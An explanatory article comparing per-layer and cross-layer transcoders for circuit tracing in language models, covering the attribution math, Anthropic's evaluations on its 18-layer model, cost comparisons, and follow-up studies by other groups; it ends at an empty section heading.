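# How per-layer transcoders compare with cross-layer transcoders in circuit tracing

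## What is a per-layer transcoder, and what does the cross-layer version change?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model gave a particular output. Researchers split the model's internal activity on a prompt into units with recognizable meanings, such as one that is active when the text is about Texas. They then work out how strongly each unit affects later ones, from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. The units come from transcoders, which are auxiliary neural networks that imitate part of the model in a form people can read. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates a single layer, so tracing a whole model takes one for every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which the AI company Anthropic used in its 2025 work on circuit tracing, covers all the layers at once, and each of its units can contribute to its own layer and every later one.

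### Why MLP layers get in the way

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds the outputs of two layers to the stream. The attention layer copies information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

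Individual neurons in an MLP layer are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. The standard remedy has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the vector at one place in the model from a few directions in a much larger learned set. Each direction belongs to a feature, and many features have a recognizable meaning.

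SAEs describe what a model represents at one place, but circuit tracing requires knowing how features at one place affect features at the next. If one SAE sits before an MLP layer and another after it, the whole nonlinear layer lies between their features. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains, a common estimate of an early feature's effect on a later one multiplies the early feature's activation by a gradient taken through the MLP layer, and that gradient changes from prompt to prompt. If the estimate shows that a feature for Polish surnames activated some later feature on one prompt, it doesn't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames do it on other prompts.

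### A sparse stand-in for one MLP layer

Dunefsky and colleagues took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail: train the sparse network to go from the MLP layer's input to its output, so that it replaces the nonlinear step. For an input vector $x$, their transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each feature has one row of $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and one column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, which the feature writes into the output in proportion to its activation. There are far more features than dimensions in $x$. Training minimizes

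$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error against the true MLP output. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity.

The attribution rule follows in a few steps. Take a feature $j$ in some later layer, with encoder vector $e_j$. Before the ReLU, its value is the dot product of $e_j$ with the residual stream, plus a constant. The stream is a sum, so the dot product splits into one term for each earlier contribution, and an earlier MLP layer accounts for $e_j \cdot MLP(x)$. If that layer's transcoder is a good approximation, its output can stand in for the MLP's, and that output is itself a sum of decoder vectors $d_i$ weighted by activations $z_i$. Feature $i$ therefore contributes

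$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection between the two features on every prompt.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. Feature A in layer 4 has the decoder vector (2, 0, 1), and feature B in layer 7 has the encoder vector (1, 3, −0.5). Their dot product is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so when A has activation 4, it contributes 6 to B. Feature C, also in layer 4, has activation 1 and the decoder vector (0, −1, 2), whose dot product with B's encoder vector is −4. If nothing else writes to the stream and B's constant is −0.5, B's value is 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and B is active. If A's activation is only 2 on another prompt and C's is unchanged, A contributes 3 and B's value is −1.5. The ReLU then sets B's activation to zero, although the connection between A and B is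 still 1.5.

That last step shows a limit of the rule. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), states that the rule divides up the input to a feature that is already active, but does not establish that any one contributor made it fire. The survey adds that the fixed term belongs to the transcoder. The term holds for the model itself only as far as the approximation is good, and the rule does not propagate the approximation error.

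Another worry in 2024 was that transcoders might be less interpretable or less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs of the MLP layer. They shuffled the features and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE. They found 41 transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE. This difference is too small to show that transcoders are more interpretable, but it is decent evidence that they are not much less so. They also swapped transcoders and SAEs into GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. At equal sparsity the transcoders did as well as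 the SAEs or better, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders only.

Later comparisons of accuracy disagree. Shi and colleagues note the opposite result from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, where transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) still recommends switching from SAEs to transcoders. Its transcoder features scored higher on interpretability on average, and where reconstruction was worse, a linear bypass from input to output fixed it, according to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025). For tracing, the attribution rule is a reason to use transcoders even if they are somewhat less accurate.

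### From one layer to an attribution graph

To trace a whole model, researchers train one transcoder for each MLP layer and replace every MLP with its transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call the result a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the Anthropic paper that set out the current method. Attention works as before. Each transcoder's output is slightly wrong, so later transcoders receive slightly wrong inputs and errors compound with depth.

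To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction at every token position, and add that difference back as a constant. The local model then exactly reproduces the original's activations and output on that prompt. Adding the differences back guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

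Two other nonlinear operations remain between features. Attention patterns determine which positions each token draws information from, and normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before it enters a layer. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values the original model produced on the given prompt. This makes everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input linear, so the attribution rule extends to paths that run through attention to other token positions.

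The attribution graph is the map of these linear effects. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library for the method, list its four kinds of node:

- input nodes, for the tokens of the prompt;
- feature nodes, for each active feature at each position;
- error nodes, for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict;
- logit nodes, for the candidate next tokens.

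An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function, apart from any constant. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward from the output stops when it reaches one. A graph in which errors carry much of the influence therefore explains little. Attention is also frozen, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it.

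Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about a fifth less of the model's behavior.

Many researchers do all of this with a set of PLTs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models using per-layer ReLU transcoders with 163,840 features each.

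### Letting a feature write to later layers

Anthropic's CLT keeps the encoders and changes the decoders. A feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for each later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

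Apart from its constant, a PLT has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. In a CLT, the features at layer 1 help predict every MLP output in the model, and the prediction for the last layer uses features from every layer.

Using a CLT changes the edges in the graph. Suppose that feature A from the earlier example belongs to a CLT and writes (2, 0, 1) at layer 4, (1, 0, 0) at layer 5 and (1, 0, 2) at layer 6. All three vectors reach the stream before B reads it at layer 7, and they sum to (4, 0, 3). The dot product of this sum with B's encoder is 2.5. Since A's activation is 4, a single edge from A to B, with weight 10, combines what A writes at all three layers. A set of PLTs would need further features at layers 5 and 6 to write the other two vectors, and the graph would show these features as extra nodes on paths from A to B.

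Because the reconstructions overlap, the layers of a CLT have to train together. Ameisen and colleagues minimize the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ end to end, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it becomes, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. The ceiling is the same for a feature that writes to one layer and a feature that writes to ten. In place of ReLU they use JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. They found this combination modestly better than the alternatives they tried.

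The extra decoders are motivated by a hypothesis that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, they describe two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier layer to the later one. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could split a single step between two MLP layers. The PLT at each of those layers would then learn its own version of the same feature.

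The norm, or overall length, of the residual stream also grows exponentially with depth in many models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their own 18-layer research model. The model normalizes the stream before each read, so a vector written once shrinks relative to the whole as the stream grows. If the norm grew 5% a layer, the vector would lose almost 40% of its relative size over ten layers. They argue that a model has to amplify information repeatedly to keep it legible. PLTs represent each round of amplification with another feature, while a CLT can represent the whole series with one.

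A PLT reconstructs only what its own MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that merely persists in the stream does not produce a chain of similar PLT features. If the transcoders are accurate, such a chain reflects several MLP layers writing similar things. Because a vector stays in the stream until something cancels it, a PLT feature at layer 4 can have a direct edge to a feature at layer 17. An SAE on the residual stream has to rebuild everything present at its layer, so SAEs at successive layers repeat features for the same persisting vector. In a hypothetical example by Lindsey and colleagues, per-layer SAEs need 13 features to represent three concepts.

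It is harder to tell whether those layers share one step or perform several in sequence. Lindsey and colleagues trained a related network on all layers at once and found that many features had substantial decoder vectors across most of the model. This is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but they noted that a feature produced at one layer and amplified at the next would look much the same. They also warned that cross-layer features probably describe a different causal process from the one the model uses. That concern underlies the later dispute over whether CLT graphs skip steps.

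### What the extra decoders cost

Let a model have L layers and a transcoder N features per layer. Each PLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so a full set of PLTs holds 2LN vectors. A CLT also has LN encoder vectors. Its decoders are more numerous, because there is a separate decoder matrix for every pair of a reading layer and a target layer, as the description of the training library *CLT-Forge* (2026) sets out. Features at the first layer need L decoder vectors each, features at the second need L − 1, and features at the last need one. The CLT total is

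$$LN + \frac{NL(L+1)}{2}$$

vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide. Anthropic's research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT spans 17 layers. With 10 million features in all, a set of PLTs for that model holds 20 million vectors and a CLT 100 million. The decoder term grows with the square of the depth, and the decoders have to be in memory during joint training, whereas PLTs can train a few layers at a time.

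Matching PLTs and CLTs on features is therefore different from matching them on parameters. Anthropic's CLTs scored better than PLTs with the same number of features, but the CLTs had several times as many parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by several research groups, roughly matched parameters instead. On GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, they gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLT 32,768 per layer. By the formulas above, the PLTs had about 3.1 million vectors and the CLT about 2.9 million, although the PLTs had four times as many features.

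## What did Anthropic find when it compared the two?

With the same number of features, Anthropic's CLTs did better than its PLTs on every measure of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability that Ameisen and colleagues reported, and the CLTs' attribution graphs had shorter paths and fewer gaps. When the researchers matched training cost instead, CLTs still did better on some measures and about the same on others.

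### The models and the prompts

The comparison used 18L, the research model with 17 MLP layers. It was trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained CLTs with 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million features in total, and sets of PLTs with the same totals. The largest total is about 590,000 features per layer. They also trained the bigger transcoders for longer (about 3 billion tokens for the largest CLT), so any improvement with size is partly due to the extra training. Anthropic also trained CLTs on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its published comparison with PLTs is on 18L.

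The researchers used the model's own MLP neurons as a baseline that needs no training. They set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Strong neuron activations tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones, so a high threshold leaves a small, fairly readable set of active neurons, but it also discards much of what the layer computes.

The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed the most obvious continuations. Graphs take a lot of computation, so the graph scores come from 260 prompts.

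### How closely the transcoders imitate the model

The hardest test runs the full replacement model without error corrections, so the transcoders receive distorted inputs unlike those they were trained on. The researchers measured how often this model and the original had the same most likely next token. With the largest CLT, they agreed 50% of the time. Agreement rose with the number of features, and at any given number it was lower for PLTs. Readers can only estimate the gap from the plot, because the paper shows the PLT averages for this and the other measures as curves and doesn't give the figures in the text.

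A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor substitute for it, though agreement would be higher on ordinary text. The researchers excluded prompts where the model was very confident of the next token. If a model gives one token a probability of 95%, a moderate error in the MLP outputs will probably leave that token on top. Because agreement is low, tracing relies on the local replacement model, which adds the errors back.

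Reconstruction error is a less demanding test, because every transcoder gets the original model's activations as input. PLTs had a worse trade-off between error and L0 than CLTs, and thresholded neurons had a much worse one. The largest CLT for 18L had a normalized error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, and an L0 of 88 summed over layers, or about five active features per layer for each token. With a constant sparsity penalty, larger 18L CLTs had lower error and roughly the same L0. The largest CLT for Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7% and a summed L0 of 235.

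Part of the CLT's lead here comes from how L0 counts features. A CLT feature that reads at layer 3 and helps reconstruct layers 3 to 12 counts once, whereas PLTs might need ten active features to write the same vectors. The difference is clearest at the last layer, where a CLT can use all 88 active features to predict the output, while a set of PLTs with the same summed L0 has about five. Summed L0 is still a sensible measure for tracing, since every active feature becomes a node that somebody may have to interpret.

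The extra decoders would be useless, however, if the outputs of different MLP layers had nothing in common. The cross-layer transcoder's better trade-off is therefore evidence that features read at one layer help predict the outputs of later layers, though it doesn't show that those layers share one computational step.

### Whether the features are easier to interpret

Two automated tests used Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the judge. In the sort test, Ameisen and colleagues picked two features at random and showed Claude the passages that activated each one most strongly. They then showed it other passages that activated only one of the two features and asked which one. The contrastive test used pairs of prompts that differed in only one important respect. The researchers found features that were active on only one prompt in a pair, showed Claude what normally activates each feature,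 and asked which prompt had activated it. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

CLT features scored higher than PLT features on both tests, and CLT scores improved with size. With a high enough threshold, neurons scored about as well as features from the smallest transcoders, but cutting off activations at that level damaged the model's behavior much more than swapping in transcoders did. In the comments on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post announcing the research, one reader put the error on the sort test at around 10% and called the numbers slightly concerning, but acknowledged that some of the mistakes might be Claude's. Two features picked at random usually have little in common, so even a vague idea of what each one represents should be enough to tell them apart.

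Larger CLTs also learn narrower features, which is a reason not to read too much into the improvement with size. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that promote this word. One feature in their smallest CLT was active on six of the twelve prompts, but in the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. A narrow feature is probably easier for a judge to recognize, but a graph needs several of them to represent one idea.

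These tests have a more basic limit for choosing between PLTs and CLTs. They measure how well somebody can tell when a feature is active, which depends on its encoder, but the two designs differ in their decoders. The scores are good evidence that letting features write to many layers doesn't make them harder to recognize, but they don't test whether the connections between features are right.

### Shorter paths through the graph

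Attribution graphs are the reason for training these transcoders, and the largest differences appeared there. To compare graphs, the researchers first needed a measure of how much one node influences another. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature receives 6 from one feature, −3 from another and 1 from an error node, the three shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

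$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers paths with one edge, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. Because of the absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that excites it, and opposing influences never cancel.

Average path length is the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, weighted by path strength. Across the evaluation prompts, short paths carried more of the influence in graphs from the 10-million-feature CLT than in graphs from PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues count this among the most important advantages of CLTs, since a reader has fewer links to interpret. In their example of one prompt, an analogy between countries and their capitals, the average path length was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. A typical path passed through one or two features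 in the CLT graph and two or three in the PLT graph. Much of the shortening came from merging runs of similar features, such as a series of PLT features that all represent Copenhagen.

### Completeness and replacement

The other two graph measures concern error nodes, where tracing has to stop. The *completeness score* is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of the total strength of all paths into the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error node. Unlike the replacement score, completeness gives partial credit for a path that a reader can follow most of the way back.

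Both scores can be described in terms of a random trace backward from the output. At each node, the trace moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share, and it ends when it reaches a token or an error node. Completeness is the fraction of moves that avoid error nodes. The replacement score is the probability that the trace ends at a token. A single move to an error node ends the trace, and a longer path has more moves where this can happen.

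The paper's example is a line from patent-office correspondence, "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". Completeness was similar for the two graphs, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLT. In another of the paper's examples, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowered completeness by twice that difference. The replacement scores differed more, at 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the PLT graph.

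Differences in path length can account for nearly all of that. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every move avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, and that every path has the average length from the capital-city example. The expected replacement scores are then

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

for the CLT and the PLTs respectively, close to the real values. If the PLT graph kept its completeness of 0.78 but had the CLT's path length, its expected score would be about 0.56. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck.

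A second calculation avoids that problem by using only the patent-office scores. A trace that ends at an error node moves to an error node exactly once, so dividing the share of traces that end in errors by the share of moves that go to error nodes gives the average number of moves per trace. This assumes that completeness also counts the moves out of the output node. The average is about 2.0 for the CLT (0.39 / 0.20) and about 2.9 for the PLTs (0.63 / 0.22), so the PLT graph had longer paths on this prompt too. Both averages are lower than the corresponding path lengths would be, because they include the traces that errors cut short.

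The higher replacement score and the shorter paths are therefore not independent evidence for CLTs. A higher score is useful because a reader can trace more of the influence on the output back to the prompt. But the score would rise whether a CLT had merged redundant features or left out a step that the model really performs, since either change gives a path fewer chances to run into an error.

Ameisen and colleagues plotted both scores for unpruned graphs across the full set of prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved both scores more than any other change of method, and adding features brought large but diminishing returns. They also published CLT and PLT graphs side by side for a random sample of the evaluation prompts and a set of simpler prompts on arithmetic, analogies and factual recall, so anyone can check whether the two featured examples are typical.

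### Matching on cost instead of features

All of these results compare transcoders with equal numbers of features, which gives the CLT about five times as many parameters on 18L. They don't show how PLTs would perform with as many parameters as the CLT. With equal numbers of features, a CLT would have about seven times as many parameters as PLTs on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and about eleven times as many on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42.

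Ameisen and colleagues found that, at a fixed training cost, CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and comparably on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the higher cost of each feature. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective as PLTs for understanding circuits, and probably more so.

This result is weaker than the one at equal feature counts, but I think it is fairer to quote when someone is deciding what to train.

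 It also comes from one model of modest depth, and the balance could shift on a deeper one, where each CLT feature costs more.

Anthropic's software may understate how well CLTs can perform for a given amount of computation, because it processes every feature, including the great majority that are inactive on a given token. Sparse kernels, which skip inactive features, would save more computation for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders because most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. In principle, they could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Anthropic hadn't implemented them, and one obstacle is that its JumpReLU training method also sends learning signals to some inactive features.

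Training a CLT also takes more network bandwidth than training a PLT. Anthropic spreads the features over many chips, each of which computes a partial prediction, and the chips then combine their results. A CLT's partial predictions cover every later layer, so the bandwidth each chip needs is greater by a factor equal to the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time optimizing communication between chips. A group without that engineering experience could find that PLTs take fewer resources to train in practice, even when both need the same amount of arithmetic.

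For outside groups, the paper estimates what a CLT would cost on two of Google's open models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 hours |

The times are based on chips running at half their peak speed. The amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so PLTs with the same 2 million features would take roughly 30 hours on the smaller model. A university laboratory could afford to train the CLT on the smaller model, but training one on the 9B model is a serious expense for a tool whose usefulness would still have to be shown. Anthropic argues that the expense is justified because a CLT is trained once and can then produce any number of graphs.

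Ameisen and colleagues suggest a possible compromise in which all features share one linear transformation from each layer to the next, instead of each feature having a separate decoder vector for every target layer. They suspect this might capture most of the benefit of CLTs with less compute, but they had not tried it. They also stress that the rest of their method works with PLTs, or even with raw neurons, and they expect other groups to get interesting results from either.

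## Do other groups find the same advantage?

So far, CLTs have also outperformed PLTs on language models in two comparisons published after Anthropic's paper. In one of them, the CLTs had a modest lead even though the PLTs had slightly more parameters. However, some of the researchers had also worked on Anthropic's paper, and the two designs performed about equally well on an image model.

### A comparison with matched parameters

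The most thorough test is in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It isn't fully independent, because its core contributors include Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the first two authors on Anthropic's paper. But none of the five people who wrote the part comparing transcoders is an author on that paper.

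Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained many transcoders on GPT-2 small, each on 100 million tokens of text. To roughly match parameter counts, they gave the CLTs a quarter as many features as the PLTs, which left the CLTs with about 6% fewer parameters. They varied the sparsity of each design and computed replacement scores for unpruned graphs on 260 prompts. GPT-2's residual stream has an unusually large norm at the first token, which distorts the scores, so they put an extra end-of-text token before each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

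At a given L0, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs. This held in the range that matters for tracing, which is a few hundred active features per token or fewer. PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B, a newer open model from Meta.

Extra parameters can't explain the CLT's lead in this test, which was the main objection to Anthropic's comparison at equal feature counts. But the transcoders were trained on only about 100 million tokens, compared with about 3 billion for Anthropic's largest CLT. The short training may have held the PLTs back more, since they had four times as many features to learn from the same text. The test also can't show whether the shorter paths are accurate, because the replacement score rises whenever paths get shorter, whatever the reason.

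### Cheaper ways to get the benefit

If CLTs do better because their features can act at several layers, a cheaper design with the same ability might do as well. One candidate is the skip transcoder, the PLT with a linear bypass from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Its prediction for an MLP layer with input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

and the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to the last term. Suppose a feature writes a vector at layer 4. That vector is part of the input to layer 5, where $W_{skip}$ transforms it and writes the result back to the stream. The feature therefore acts as if it had a decoder at layer 5 as well, and the same thing happens at each later layer. All features share the skip matrices, so the cost is small. The idea is close to the compromise that Ameisen and colleagues had suggested but not tried.

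On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but Lindsey and colleagues found that their replacement scores were generally lower too, except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs had a net advantage over ordinary PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

The squared error and the replacement score can differ because the bypass input $x$ contains errors from earlier transcoders as well as contributions from tokens and earlier features. All of $W_{skip}\,x$ can lower the squared error, but only the part that comes from tokens and features can raise the replacement score, since influence that starts at an error node can't be traced. The researchers suspect that the bypass also amplifies old errors by passing them from layer to layer.

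On GPT-2, skip PLTs don't capture most of the benefit of CLTs. They would be expected to if a CLT's extra decoders simply carried features through the part of an MLP layer's computation that is roughly linear. The joint report leaves why CLTs work as an open question.

Incremental CLTs save memory in another way. An incremental CLT has only one decoder matrix per target layer, shared by the features from all earlier layers, so the prediction simplifies to

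$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

A program can keep a running sum of the activations and multiply it by one matrix at each layer, which takes no more arithmetic than a PLT with the same number of features. Training still needs more memory for activations, because the layers have to train together.

Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of similar size. With a skip connection added, they did about as well as ordinary CLTs. This is the most promising of the designs that use fewer resources, although the researchers were still investigating the result. The sizes were also only roughly matched, since an incremental CLT with 98,304 features per layer has about 2.4 million vectors, a fifth fewer than the CLT. Another variant reused each feature's decoder vector at every target layer, with learned adjustments to its strength, and did no better than the incremental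 CLT.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried changing the training objective. They used a skip PLT to replace all of GPT-2's MLPs at once, without error corrections, and trained it further to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction error hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original's outputs more closely while its graphs become slightly less complete.

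### Google DeepMind's graphs

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) compared graph size more directly in *Gemma Scope 2*. Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Callum McDougall, who led the work, is also an author of Anthropic's paper, so this isn't a fully independent replication either.

McDougall and colleagues ranked the feature nodes in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLT graphs needed fewer nodes than transcoder graphs. The researchers report that CLT graphs generally had fewer nodes and edges, but their published curves cover only one prompt on the 1B model, "The National Data Authority (N". This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it gives little idea of the effect's average size.

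Skip connections reduced reconstruction error and the number of nodes needed in both designs here. Together with the Llama result, this suggests that skip PLTs' poor performance on GPT-2 may not extend to newer models.

The way they trained the CLTs also suggests that single-layer models repeat features across layers. To save time, they built each CLT from features of single-layer models they had already trained. At first, this produced redundant features, with several at different layers representing roughly the same concept. They fixed this by working up from the earliest layer and, for each feature chosen, excluding the most similar one in each later layer. Duplicates were evidently common enough to cause trouble. But the paper describes the procedure for SAEs, and SAEs on the residual stream repeat features even when a vector merely persists from one layer to the next, so this is weak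 evidence about PLTs.

### An image model where the lead disappears

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of transcoder on a vision model, CLIP ViT-B/32. The model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds one summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image, and classifies the image by comparing that vector with text descriptions of the possible labels. The researchers replaced MLP layers with transcoders, let the errors build up, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. The table gives the accuracy in percent with all 12 MLP layers replaced.

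| Image set | Original model | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

PLTs did slightly better when the transcoders handled every token, and CLTs did when the transcoders handled only the summary token, but most of the gaps are too small to matter. Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured which layers contribute to a CLT's reconstructions, using a related model with smaller patches. Each layer's reconstruction came mostly from that layer's own features for patch tokens, but from many layers' features for the summary token. This fits the pattern in the table, because a CLT has little to gain where its extra decoders contribute little.

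This doesn't contradict the language-model results, because the experiment measured accuracy, not the size or completeness of graphs. The transcoders were also much less sparse. Each had 128 active features per layer for every token, or 1,536 across all layers, compared with 88 for Anthropic's largest CLT on 18L. With so many active features, PLTs may be able to repeat features across layers without losing accuracy as they do at lower L0.

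### Studies that train only cross-layer transcoders

Several other papers use CLTs successfully but don't train PLTs for comparison, so they can't show which design is better. In *CLT-Forge*, the clearest case, CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, in line with earlier CLTs. The paper's introduction describes CLT graphs as much more compact than PLT graphs, but it cites the joint report for this and doesn't compare their sizes itself.

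The interpretability company Goodfire tested whether CLTs recover a mechanism that researchers had already found by other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to predict a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 49,152 features per layer and a summed L0 of 79. The CLT's replacement model matched the right token 59% of the time.

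The CLT's features that promote large numbers behaved differently from the neurons. Some promoted the same large numbers whatever the starting year, and one had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from training transcoders to be sparse, which would affect PLTs too. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same behavior with PLTs in 2024 but used a different method to find circuits, so the two studies don't show how PLTs compare with CLTs.

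Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used CLTs to study small models trained on five languages. They found features shared between languages in the middle layers and more language-specific ones near the input and output. They rely on earlier work for the claim that CLTs simplify graphs, and say that few studies use CLTs because they are hard to train at scale.

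The most recent of these papers, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of choosing which features are active in a CLT for Qwen3-8B. Despite its name, the one called Per-Layer TopK still uses a CLT, with decoders for all later layers, and activates exactly ten features at every layer. The paper's own method activates 360 in total, and their distribution across layers is learned during training. It raised the average replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902.

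The choice of active features alone can change a CLT's replacement score by 0.04, so comparing a PLT from one study with a CLT from another, with different models and prompts, gives only weak evidence about which is better. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the CLT with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, probably because it had 452 active features instead of 360.

### Why researchers still use per-layer transcoders

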